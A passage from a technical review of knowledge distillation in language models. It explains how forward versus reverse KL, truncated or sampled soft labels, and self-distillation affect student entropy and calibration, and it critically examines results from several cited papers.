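Small students usually stop well short of their teacher's probabilities, and then the direction of the KL divergence starts to matter. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove an exact result for forward KL. Once training has converged,

$$\bar H(q) = \bar H(p) + \overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where the bars are averages over all the positions in the training text. The student's entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus whatever mismatch training failed to remove. A student that falls short of its teacher ends up less certain than the teacher on average, by exactly the amount it falls short.

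The proof rests on temperature. Multiply all of the student's logits by a number slightly above 1, which is the same as slightly lowering its temperature. If training has converged, this can't change the average loss to first order, because otherwise training would still have somewhere to go. Working out the derivative shows that the student's average logit must be the same whether its own probabilities or the teacher's do the weighting:

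$$\overline{\sum_j q_j z_j} = \overline{\sum_j p_j z_j}$$

Since $\log q_j$ is $z_j$ minus a term that is the same for every token, the student's entropy, $-\sum_j q_j \log q_j$, and its cross-entropy with the teacher, $-\sum_j p_j \log q_j$, are also equal on average. The cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

For an example, take two questions that a weak student can't tell apart, so it has to give both the same probabilities. The teacher can tell them apart:

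| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, question 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Teacher, question 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

Under forward KL, the student does best by averaging the teacher's two distributions. This leaves a divergence of 0.30, which is the difference between 0.74 and 1.04. If the true labels follow the teacher's probabilities, this student answers B with 50% confidence and is right half the time, so its confidence reflects that it has less information than its teacher.

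The identity requires the student to have a softmax output whose logits training can scale up or down, as standard language models do. Training must have reached a stationary point, and the averages must be taken over the same kind of text that the student trained on. The student doesn't have to be close to the teacher, and the text can come from any source. The identity holds only on average, so the student can still be more certain than the teacher in a particular context, unless it can adjust its temperature separately in every context.

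Ordinary training on human text is a special case in which the "teacher" is the unknown distribution that the text came from, and each next token is one sample from it. The identity then predicts that a model's average entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, from 70 million to 32 billion parameters, and found close agreement even though developers usually stop training before full convergence. After OLMo 2's developers finetuned the models on example responses, the equality held on the finetuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. Finetuning also lowered entropy everywhere. This drop is consistent with the theorem because forward KL raises entropy only relative to the teacher, and the finetuning data had low entropy to begin with.

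### Why reverse KL usually sharpens the student

Reverse KL splits into two terms that pull in opposite directions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j - H(q)$$

The first term is large whenever the student puts probability on tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher, and minimizing it alone would move all of the student's probability to the teacher's top token. The second term counters this by lowering the loss as the student's entropy rises. Their sum is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. A student that can't do so usually puts little probability on any token to which the teacher might assign a very low probability.

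In the two-question example, A is nearly impossible for question 2 and C for question 1, so only B is plausible for both. A student trained to minimize reverse KL assigns B a probability of 0.78, and its entropy falls below the teacher's. It gives the same answer as the forward-KL student and is also right half the time, so its confidence is 28 percentage points too high.

Reverse KL does not always make the student more confident than the teacher. If the teacher instead gave A 0.98 for question 1 and C 0.98 for question 2, with 0.01 on each of the other answers, every answer would have a probability of 0.01 on at least one question. The reverse-KL student would then split most of its probability between A and C and have an entropy of 0.85, against the teacher's 0.11. Zucchet and Linderman saw a similar reversal in a toy model, a single linear layer with a softmax and a vocabulary of 64 tokens.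 When there were few contexts to learn, the student matched the teacher and the direction of KL made no difference. With more contexts, reverse KL lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's, and with more still, entropy suddenly jumped above it. The same happened when the teacher spread its probability over many tokens, because few tokens were then strongly penalized and the entropy term dominated the loss. In their experiments on real language models, they found no such increase on average with reverse KL.

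Sharpening can increase log loss, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. When Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, log loss on text was 2.75 with forward KL and 3.37 with reverse KL. Training without a teacher gave 2.81.

### The loss matters more than who wrote the text

On-policy distillation usually combines text written by the student with reverse KL, so either could make the student's output less varied. The two are paired because reverse KL over whole responses is an average over the student's responses, while forward KL is an average over the teacher's. For single tokens, however, a developer can combine either direction of KL with either source of text.

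Zucchet and Linderman tested forward and reverse KL on both teacher-written and student-written text, using math problems. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base and the teachers were three larger Qwen3 models, which made twelve runs. They sampled the teachers' text at temperature 1 without truncation to keep it faithful to the teachers' distributions. However, they dropped the roughly one-third of responses that didn't reach a final answer within 4,096 tokens. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text produced higher entropy than training on the teacher's text, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. So the usual low entropy of on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL, and the on-policy text slightly counteracts it.

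Each of the twelve runs used a single random seed, so the ratio is approximate. The ordering seems more reliable, because Zhao and colleagues had already found it with the same student and two of the same teachers, averaging their training curves over three runs. In their longer setting, which allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens, reverse KL drove entropy close to zero and often pushed responses toward the length limit. However, both papers ran this four-way comparison only on math problems and with one very small student.

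Reverse KL, which lowers the student's entropy, improved average accuracy by about 2.5 points in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. It did not consistently improve the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, which suggests that the attempts had become more alike. The lower-entropy students were also poor starting points for reinforcement learning, which requires varied attempts. One reverse-KL student started at about 45% on a math benchmark and fell to about 36% during reinforcement learning, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to about 45%.

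Some of the accuracy gap may come from how answers are sampled rather than from differences in knowledge. When Zucchet and Linderman sampled answers at temperature 1, their forward-KL students did worse than the untrained student, perhaps because a high-entropy student is more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. At temperature 0.6, all twelve trained students did better than the untrained student, scoring 43.0% to 46.3% against 42.9%.

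### Self-distillation and entropy collapse

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that gets extra help, such as a correct solution to the problem. The student gets only the problem and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. This can improve a model without a stronger teacher, but the extra help also makes the teacher more certain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the teacher's average entropy must fall whenever the extra material contains useful information about how to solve the problem. The student therefore learns to match a level of certainty that depends on material it won't have in use. They report that models trained this way also overstate their confidence in words.

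The extra material given to the teacher can also narrow the range of answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) considers teachers that are shown a correct response written by the model itself. Solutions the model produces often are more likely to appear in those responses, so training can make them even more common, even when rarer solutions are equally correct. Ideal reinforcement learning would preserve the ratio between equally correct solutions.

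Because the teacher comes from the student, a sharper student produces a sharper teacher, which can sharpen the student further. Zucchet and Linderman tested this by training Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, again with one seed per setting. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed under a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, but not when the teacher was a slowly updated average of past students. Experiments with a smaller model on grade-school math showed the same pattern over three seeds. In longer runs of that experiment, with one seed each, only pure forward KL ended with more entropy than it started with.

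Developers of self-distillation methods seem to have learned by trial and error to work around reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman note that one method's default settings keep entropy stable, and that another method's code uses forward KL, although its paper reports reverse KL.

### Why entropy is not calibration

Entropy depends only on the student's probabilities, whereas calibration also depends on how often its answers are right. A student that gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats whether its top answer is right 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Raising entropy helps an overconfident student and hurts an underconfident one. In open-ended text, much of the entropy comes from choices of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right.

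The forward-KL identity sets the student's average uncertainty equal to its average loss, which is a weaker condition than calibration. A student can satisfy it while being overconfident on half of its predictions and underconfident on the other half. The identity also applies to the text the student trained on, whereas a deployed model continues from its own output. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that models' entropy per word rises as they generate, while a perfectly calibrated generator's would stay constant. Cao, Valiant and Liang found the same rise in models with up to about 70 billion parameters. On stories and encyclopedia text, entropy rose about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones.

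They also found that instruction tuning makes models more certain (lower entropy) but worse at predicting human text (higher log loss), and the largest of them had too little entropy instead of too much. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to check calibration, but it doesn't measure calibration. Near-complete entropy collapse is a partial exception, because a model that is almost certain of everything can be calibrated only if it is almost always right.

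### Changing the loss to correct overconfidence

Adding forward KL is the obvious remedy if reverse KL sharpens students' predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that a mixture of the two with a large forward-KL weight prevented entropy collapse in long responses, with little or no loss of accuracy. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) proposes using reverse KL at every token and adding forward KL only where the teacher's entropy is high.

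Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, changed the loss in a different way and also measured calibration. They started from the cheapest version of on-policy distillation, which compares teacher and student only on the token $y$ that the student actually wrote. In that version, the gradient on the token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = \bigl(\log q_y - \log p_y\bigr)(1 - q_y)$$

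The last factor shrinks toward zero as the student becomes confident. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.70, the student is badly overconfident, but the gradient is only 0.0035. If the vocabulary had just two tokens, the gradient averaged over many draws would be about 0.04, and about nine-tenths of it would come from the 1% of draws in which the student picked the other token.

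The Bernoulli loss treats each written token as a yes-or-no question, "this token or any other?", and trains the student to match the teacher's probability of yes:

$$L = -p_y \log q_y - (1 - p_y)\log(1 - q_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = q_y - p_y$$

In the example, the gradient rises from 0.0035 to 0.29, the same student-minus-teacher difference that a full soft label gives for that token. The loss is equivalent to a ghost-token label with K = 1, except that the token it keeps is sampled from the student.

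In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct taught Qwen3-1.7B to solve math problems. About 72% of the tokens the student wrote had a probability above 0.9. These tokens supplied 2.4% of the total gradient under the standard loss and 46.5% under the Bernoulli loss. The student's average score on five math benchmarks was 44.4 with the standard loss and 51.8 with the Bernoulli loss, and two further training seeds gave almost the same gap. The improvement remained when the researchers scaled down the Bernoulli loss so that its gradient matched the standard one in size, so larger steps don't explain it. With three other teacher–student pairs, the gains were 1.0 to 2.1 points.

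The stronger push on confident tokens made the student less confident. The Bernoulli loss moved more tokens out of the range above 0.9 than the other losses did, even when the researchers scored all the students on identical text. To test whether this carried over to whole answers, they sampled eight responses to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. They measured confidence as the share of responses that agreed on the most common answer. The student trained with the Bernoulli loss had a lower ECE than the one trained with the standard loss, and its most common answer was right more often.

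This evidence is encouraging but limited. The paper plots ECE as a difference from the standard loss, gives only point estimates on a single benchmark, and uses eight responses, which measure confidence only coarsely. Higher accuracy would also reduce an overconfident student's ECE even if its confidence stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better confidence estimates.

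## Calibration after training on full, truncated and top-1 labels

The gradients imply that a student trained on a calibrated teacher's full distribution should also be calibrated, while truncated or top-1 labels should make it overconfident. Two research groups tested this by training language models from scratch on different labels. Both measured next-token confidence on human text, counting the actual next token as correct.

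### Full labels against top-1 labels

Busbridge and colleagues trained seven teachers on C4, a large collection of English web text, and then trained students with 198 million parameters on a separate part of it. They trained each student on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Some students learned from the teacher's full distribution at temperature 1, and others only from its most probable token.

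| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE, full labels | Student's ECE, top-1 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 million | 0.7% | 0.1% | 38.7% |
| 546 million | 0.6% | 0.4% | 33.2% |
| 975 million | 0.5% | 0.6% | 29.8% |
| 1.82 billion | 0.5% | 0.6% | 27.2% |
| 2.72 billion | 0.4% | 0.6% | 25.2% |
| 4.82 billion | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.9% |
| 7.75 billion | 0.6% | 0.6% | 21.6% |

(The paper's text gives the teachers' range as 0.4% to 0.6%, but its figure puts the smallest teacher at 0.7%.)

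These large networks are well calibrated, unlike the overconfident image classifiers of 2017. Busbridge and colleagues attribute their good calibration to the training data. The models have fewer parameters than training tokens and never see the same text twice, so they don't overfit, and overfitting is a common source of overconfidence.

Students trained on full labels were about as well calibrated as the teachers. Students trained on top-1 labels were badly overconfident, and most of their predictions fell in the highest confidence bin. With the smallest teacher, a student's confidence and accuracy differed by almost 39 percentage points on average.

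Longer training widened the difference. When the students read 128 billion tokens, about 32 times as many, ECE with full labels fell or stayed the same for every teacher and ended between 0.1% and 0.5%. With top-1 labels it rose. (The paper gives the longer run as 128 billion tokens in a heading and 512 billion in one sentence.)

### Calibrated to a different question

The top-1 students were trained to predict the teacher's top token, and they were well calibrated in the sense that their confidence matched how often they did so. A user would care more about how often the predicted token was correct. Similarly, someone who can predict which horse will be the favorite in nine races out of ten is right to be 90% sure of that prediction, even if the favorite wins only one race in three.

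Busbridge and colleagues show this by comparing the same students' confidence with three things. The figures below are the average gaps for the smallest and largest teachers.

| Student's confidence compared with | Full labels, 198M teacher | Full labels, 7.75B teacher | Top-1 labels, 198M teacher | Top-1 labels, 7.75B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it predicts the real next token | 0.1% | 0.6% | 38.7% | 21.6% |
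| How often it predicts the teacher's top token | 38.5% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| The teacher's confidence | 1.3% | 9.0% | 37.4% | 16.1% |

In the first two rows, the student trained on full labels is underconfident about the teacher's top token by nearly as much as the top-1 student is overconfident about the actual token. Longer training improved each student's calibration to its own target and worsened its calibration to the other student's target.

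The table also suggests why top-1 students looked better with larger teachers. The full-label student's confidence nearly equals its accuracy on real text, so the second row shows roughly how much more often it agrees with the teacher than it is right. That excess shrinks from 38.5 points to 18.9 as the teacher grows, probably because a small model has trouble predicting a much larger one's top token. A top-1 student of a large teacher is therefore less confident in predicting that token, which happens to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. Better labels may account for some of the improvement, but this effect could explain most of it.

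### Where full-label students differ from the teacher

Students trained on full labels matched their teachers' calibration but not their confidence. The average gap between student and teacher confidence grew from 1.3% with the smallest teacher to 9.0% with the largest. These gaps are calculated from averages within each bin, so the gaps on single predictions can be larger.

When the student's confidence was high, it matched the teacher's, but when it was low, a large teacher tended to be more confident. Sorting the predictions by the teacher's confidence instead showed that the student did worst where the teacher was most confident. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that the student hasn't properly learned the less likely outcomes, or that these outcomes are especially hard for it to reproduce.

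Much of the gap may arise because the student can't tell apart some contexts that its teacher can, which should make it less confident, as in the earlier example with two questions. If this lower confidence were a mistake, the student would be underconfident on real text, but the student of the largest teacher had an ECE of only 0.6% there.

The gap narrowed with longer training for every teacher, so it was partly due to incomplete learning. But a small student of a large teacher probably shouldn't copy all of the teacher's confidence, because it would be overconfident if it were as confident as the teacher but less accurate.

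### How many tokens are enough?

Top-1 labels are the extreme case of truncation, and developers who truncate usually keep more than one token. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text, with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models, would take 128 petabytes. They tested how far labels can be truncated without harming the student, using a well-calibrated 3-billion-parameter teacher and 300-million-parameter students. They trained each student on 10 billion tokens of web text with forward KL.

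| Training label | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 5 | 2.96 | 7.7% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |
| Real next token, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |

The students became more overconfident as K shrank, as expected, because truncation inflates the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. When the labels kept 25 or fewer tokens, the students also predicted text worse than a student trained without a teacher.

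Letting K vary improved calibration slightly. One student's labels kept enough tokens to cover 98% of the teacher's probability, up to 100 tokens. They averaged 50 tokens, and the student's ECE was 1.7%, compared with 2.2% when K was fixed at 50. A variable K keeps more tokens where the teacher's distribution is spread out, which is where a fixed K cuts off the most probability.

The smallest differences in the table are unreliable. ECE was higher with 300 tokens than with 100, although the theory predicts the opposite. The paper also lists the ECE of the student trained without a teacher as 1.2% in two tables and 0.4% in a third, with the same log loss and benchmark score, and doesn't explain the difference. A gap of less than about one percentage point could easily be noise in experiments this small, but the rise to 10.6% is far too large for that.

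The same overconfidence appeared when the researchers trained one small network to classify artificial data points and another to classify CIFAR-100 photos, so it comes from the label and isn't specific to language.

### Three places to put the missing probability

Truncation leaves some of the teacher's probability unassigned. Anshumann and colleagues tried giving it to all tokens equally, to a single ghost token, or to the actual next token in the training text. The table compares these methods with plain truncation at K = 50.

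| Where the leftover probability goes | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| All tokens equally | 2.85 | 0.4% |
| A ghost token | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| The real next token | 2.76 | 1.3% |

Spreading the leftover probability equally across the tail tokens fixed the student's calibration but made its predictions worse than with no teacher. Like label smoothing, this treated every tail token as equally likely, so the student learned false information about which wrong tokens were almost right, yet still had an excellent ECE.

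The ghost token, which doesn't specify how to divide the leftover probability, improved both measures. It closed 59% of the gap in log loss between training without a teacher and training on full labels. The researchers conclude that the student needs some guidance about the tail to close the rest of the gap.

Adding the real next token provides that guidance, but leaves some of the overconfidence in place. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the real next tokens follow the teacher's probabilities $p_j$, and the K kept tokens hold a share $S$ of the total. The leftover $1-S$ goes to token $j$ whenever $j$ is the real next token, which happens with probability $p_j$. The average label is therefore

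$$\bar t_j = \begin{cases} (2-S)\,p_j & \text{if token } j \text{ is among the K} \\ (1-S)\,p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If we keep only the Canberra token from the toy teacher, which gave it 0.70, the average label gives Canberra 0.91, compared with 1.00 for a pure top-1 label. Sydney gets 0.06 and Paris 0.003, so Sydney is still 20 times as likely as Paris. The student learns the correct ratios among the dropped tokens, but their probabilities are all too low.

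The experiments fit this pattern. With five teacher tokens, adding the real next token cut the log loss from 2.96 to 2.78, most of the way to the full-label result, but ECE fell only from 7.7% to 4.4%. Busbridge and colleagues likewise found that truncated labels hurt their students' performance unless the students also trained on the real next token.

### Drawing the tokens at random

Anshumann and colleagues found that choosing the teacher's tokens at random works better than repairing a truncated label. Their labels use each token's share of 50 random draws as its probability. For the toy teacher, the draws might include Canberra 36 times, Sydney 9, Melbourne 3 and Perth 2, giving a label of 0.72, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04. Paris is missing from this label but turns up in about one draw in a hundred.

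In importance sampling, a developer draws tokens from a distribution $r$ that can differ from the teacher's distribution $p$, and weights each draw of token $j$ by $p_j / r_j$ to compensate for drawing some tokens too often or too rarely. The researchers tried distributions proportional to $p_j^{\,t}$. Values of $t$ from 0.8 to 1.2 worked about equally well, so they used 1, which makes all the weights equal. With $t = 0$, which draws every token in the vocabulary equally often, the labels were so noisy that training failed.

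A label made of randomly drawn tokens has roughly 12 distinct tokens and takes about 36 bytes to store, at three bytes per token. A student trained on these labels had an ECE of 0.8%, against 4.7% for a student trained on the top 12 tokens. Even sampled labels with an average of 2.4 distinct tokens gave an ECE of 1.0%, while top-3 labels gave 10.6%. In each comparison, the sampled and truncated labels contain about the same number of tokens, so the amount of information stored can't explain the difference. Random draws sometimes include unlikely tokens, whereas truncation always leaves them out.

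Random sampling also preserved the quality of the predictions. Log loss was 2.77 with 2.4 distinct tokens and 2.75 with 12, the same as with full labels. Building the labels still requires access to the teacher's probabilities, because the method draws many tokens for the same context.

### Ordinary data also gives calibrated models

The results held up in a larger experiment, in which Anshumann and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the teacher to train 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens of public web text. The benchmark score is an average over language-understanding tasks, without finetuning.

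| Training label | Log loss | ECE | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real next token, no teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 |
| Random sampling, 12 distinct tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 |

The student trained without a teacher was almost perfectly calibrated. Its labels were hard, with one token at each position, but each was a real next token and therefore an unbiased sample of how people write. So in pretraining, full soft labels improve prediction but only preserve the calibration that ordinary data already provides. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also found that ECE fell as models trained on plain data generated from artificial grammars.

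Soft labels can improve calibration when ordinary training leaves a model overconfident. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) found this in machine translation, where single models were slightly overconfident but ensembles were not. A student trained on an ensemble's truncated soft labels was better calibrated than a model trained in the usual way. The researchers also measured ECE over the five most probable tokens, which tests more of the distribution than standard ECE.

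The larger experiment also shows that a developer could easily miss the harm from truncation. The top-12 student had a higher benchmark score than the student trained without a teacher, although its ECE was about 15 times as high. It also agreed with the teacher nearly as well as the full-label student did. Anshumann and colleagues measured this agreement as the share of a student's proposed tokens that the teacher would accept in speculative decoding, a method that speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text. The share was 73.0% for the top-12 student, 73.4% for the full-label student and 71.1% for the student trained without a teacher.

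A lower log loss doesn't guarantee better calibration either. The researchers trained another student with random sampling, but added some training on the real next token and used a higher learning rate for difficult tokens. Its log loss of 2.32 was the lowest of all, but its ECE was 1.7%, this time because it was underconfident. The extra weight on difficult tokens may have caused this by exaggerating the tail of the distribution.

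### When students become less confident

Lu and Liu (*Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, 2026) found that most students that benefited from distillation became less confident, as measured by entropy, but predicted text better. They compared 24 distilled students of 1.7 billion parameters with a model of the same size trained only on data. The students were trained using four teachers and six weightings of soft labels against real next tokens.

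They interpret the higher entropy as a shift of probability away from confident mistakes and toward "better-calibrated" predictions, which is plausible, but entropy and log loss alone can't establish it. The model trained on data alone had a log loss of about 2.50 on held-out text from its training source. If its entropy was also about 2.50, as the equality for ordinary pretraining predicts, it was neither overconfident nor underconfident on average. A student with a log loss of 2.46 and higher entropy than that model would then be slightly underconfident. The same change would improve calibration if the original model had been overconfident, which is more likely on unfamiliar text. Measuring ECE could help distinguish these cases.

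The researchers found better evidence about where soft labels help when they sorted tokens by how uncertain the model trained on data alone was about each one. With each teacher's best weighting, distillation improved perplexity (the exponential of log loss) by at most about 1% on the easiest tokens and by about 4% to 12% on the hardest. Label smoothing should mostly affect the easy tokens, where models are most confident, so this pattern is another reason to doubt that distillation is only a form of smoothing.

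### Soft labels and hallucination

If hard labels make models overconfident, soft labels might also reduce hallucination, the tendency to produce false or unsupported statements. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) tested this by finetuning three chat models on a public set of instructions and responses, with and without soft labels from a larger teacher. They then had the models summarize news articles and used automatic measures to estimate how well each article supported its summary.

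The improvements were small and uneven. On one news dataset, the share of summaries that a classifier judged consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for the Llama 2 student, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen 2.5. These figures use the heaviest soft-label weight tested for each model. Results for the same method varied by up to 1.7 points across training settings. A second measure, based on the model's attention to the article, worsened for Llama 2 and improved for Qwen.

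The paper concludes that soft labels reduce overconfidence and improve calibration, but it never measures the confidence of a distilled student. Its only confidence test uses multiple-choice questions to compare models before and after finetuning on hard labels. Two of the four models became more confident in their wrong answers. The test leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't measure these models' calibration either.

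Nguyen and colleagues also argue that hard labels cause overconfidence because they give all the probability to one token. The pretraining results contradict this as a general rule, since models trained on real next tokens had an ECE of 0.3%. Finetuning on a small dataset could still cause overconfidence if the model memorizes the responses. Soft labels may have made these summaries somewhat more faithful, but no one has tested whether better calibration was the reason.

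### From next tokens to whole answers

Most tokens in web text are routine, so next-token ECE is a poor measure of calibration on tokens that state facts. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 900 are routine words and 100 are names or dates. If it gets 92% of the routine words and 72% of the names and dates right, its overall accuracy is 90%. The calibration error for this bin is zero, even though the model's confidence on names and dates is 18 percentage points too high.

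Small errors also compound over a long answer. Suppose each of 20 tokens has a 90% chance of being right given the tokens before it, but the student assigns each one 94.5%, a gap of 4.5 points that is close to the top-12 student's ECE. The whole sequence then has a 12% chance of being right, but the student assigns it 32%. Even a correct probability for one exact sequence would leave out other wordings of the same answer.

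The pretraining experiments also measured confidence on human-written text, and a student may be less well calibrated on its own output. A student that matched a calibrated teacher's full distribution in every context would avoid these problems as well as the teacher does, but a low ECE for the top token is much weaker evidence that a student avoids them.

After finetuning their 3-billion-parameter students to follow instructions, Anshumann and colleagues had a larger model grade the students' whole answers. The random-sampling student averaged 65.6, the full-label student 62.2, the student pretrained without a teacher 60.2, and the top-12 student 58.0. These grades measure response quality, and the paper gives no ECE for the finetuned students, so it is unclear how much of the calibration from pretraining remained after finetuning.

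## What sampled responses lose and what repeated sampling recovers

Developers who distill a closed model usually send it a list of prompts, save one response to each, and finetune the student on the text. Fairly sampled responses match the teacher's probabilities on average, but a student that sees only one response per prompt may not have enough samples to average.

### One response per prompt

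In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) studied this case with small, old models. They finetuned a GPT-2 teacher on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. They then trained ten copies of DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, as students, each on one sampled response per question. They asked whether a student's answers to a question varied as much as the teacher's, and how much separately trained students differed from each other.

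The researchers measured variety with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for responses with similar meanings. They generated 1,000 responses per model and reduced each embedding to its position along a single axis. The student's responses covered a noticeably narrower range than the teacher's. Separately trained students also differed from each other, and much more so when the researchers slightly perturbed their starting weights. The spread of embeddings is a crude measure of doubt, because two long paraphrases of one answer may lie further apart than two short sentences that name different cities.

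The paper backs up the narrowing with a theorem. Let $p_T$ be the teacher's distribution over responses to a prompt, and $p_S$ the student's, which depends on the response the teacher happened to give. Averaging over all the students that could result,

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] \le H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) \le H(p_T)$$

The first inequality always holds because entropy is concave, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its components have on average. The second inequality is an assumption that the average student is no more spread out than the teacher, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Cui and Pei checked it using the variance of embeddings in place of entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

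The theorem doesn't say how much narrower the students get, but the gap in the first inequality has an exact size:

$$H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) - \mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, \mathbb{E}[p_S])\bigr]$$

The right-hand side measures how far individual students are from the average student. If the average student matches the teacher, the students' average entropy is lower than the teacher's by exactly this amount. Suppose many students each memorize one answer sampled from the toy teacher. About 70% of them are certain of Canberra and 20% are certain of Sydney. Each student has zero entropy, but their average prediction still has the teacher's entropy of 0.89. Narrow students and disagreement between students can thus be the same effect. If all the students agreed and their average matched the teacher, none of them would be narrower than the teacher.

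Another experiment in the paper had the opposite result. Cui and Pei trained 20 students on the same teacher responses from the same starting weights, and these students gave slightly more varied answers than the teacher. Cui and Pei argue that the theorem doesn't apply here because the training responses were fixed. That keeps the result from contradicting the theorem, but every student trains on a fixed set of responses, and its training is the same whether or not other students get different ones. They also measured variety differently in the two experiments, which may account for the conflict. In the second, they used 20 responses per model and averaged the variance over all the embedding's dimensions. The paper is therefore mixed evidence that training on single responses makes a language model's answers less varied.

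The paper's clearest evidence of lost uncertainty comes from simple classifiers trained on top-1 labels, although it interprets those results as no real change. It treats the teacher's and student's entropies as equivalent when their ranges, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, overlap. But this standard deviation measures how much entropy varies between test examples, and the averages are far more precise. For logistic regression, average entropy fell from 0.233 to 0.094 on 14,000 images of digits and from 0.800 to 0.408 on 10,000 records of forest cover. With that many examples, the sampling error in each average is only about 0.003. Accuracy hardly changed. Small neural networks also lost about half their entropy on the forest data, but not on the digits, where the teacher had almost none.

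### Averaging responses and weighting by variance

Cui and Pei propose two remedies, which they derive for linear regression, where the teacher's output is a number plus random noise. The first is to average $k$ responses to each prompt, which divides the variance of the noise by $k$ and makes separately trained students more alike. The second also mixes in the student's own prediction, giving more weight to whichever model is less noisy:

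$$w_T = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the variances of the teacher's and student's outputs. If the student's variance is four times the teacher's, the teacher's weight is 0.8.

For the language models, they also tried training on all the responses as separate examples. In the table, "variety" is the average embedding distance between ten responses to the same prompt. The R² column gives the share of the variance in a student's variety across prompts that the teacher's variety explains.

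| Training text | Similarity to expert answer | Variance between students | R² with teacher's variety | Average variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.678 |
| Five separate responses | 0.353 | 0.017 | 0.138 | 0.657 |
| Five responses, averaging | 0.365 | 0.017 | 0.144 | 0.641 |
| Five responses, variance weighting | 0.365 | 0.017 | 0.152 | 0.644 |
| Expert answers, no teacher | – | – | 0.151 | 0.505 |

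Training on more responses brought the students' answers closer to the experts', and the variety of those answers followed the teacher's more closely from prompt to prompt. Most of the improvement came from training on five separate responses, without averaging or weighting. However, the variance between students rose slightly, although the paper concludes that its methods reduce it. A student trained only on expert answers also tracked the teacher's variety as well as a student trained with the best remedy did, probably because some prompts invite more varied answers from any model.

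Averaging also seems unsuited to passing on uncertainty. In regression, it removes the spread to give a better estimate of the one number the teacher would output without noise. Text responses, such as seven of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney", have no average, and the paper doesn't explain how it averages text. Keeping the responses separate preserves their frequencies, which the student needs to learn how unsure the teacher was.

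### When a single response is enough

A student pools what it learns across similar prompts. Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions about capitals that the student can't tell apart by difficulty. The teacher names the right city 70% of the time and the country's largest city 20% of the time. With one response per question, the student sees about 700 right answers and 200 largest cities, and it fits them best by assigning those two kinds of answer probabilities of about 70% and 20%. The sampling error on the 70% is about 1.4 percentage points. Ten responses to each of 100 such questions would make the estimate no more precise, since the number of draws is the same. Pretraining relies on the same pooling because most long stretches of text occur only once, yet it produced well-calibrated models in the work of Anshumann and colleagues.

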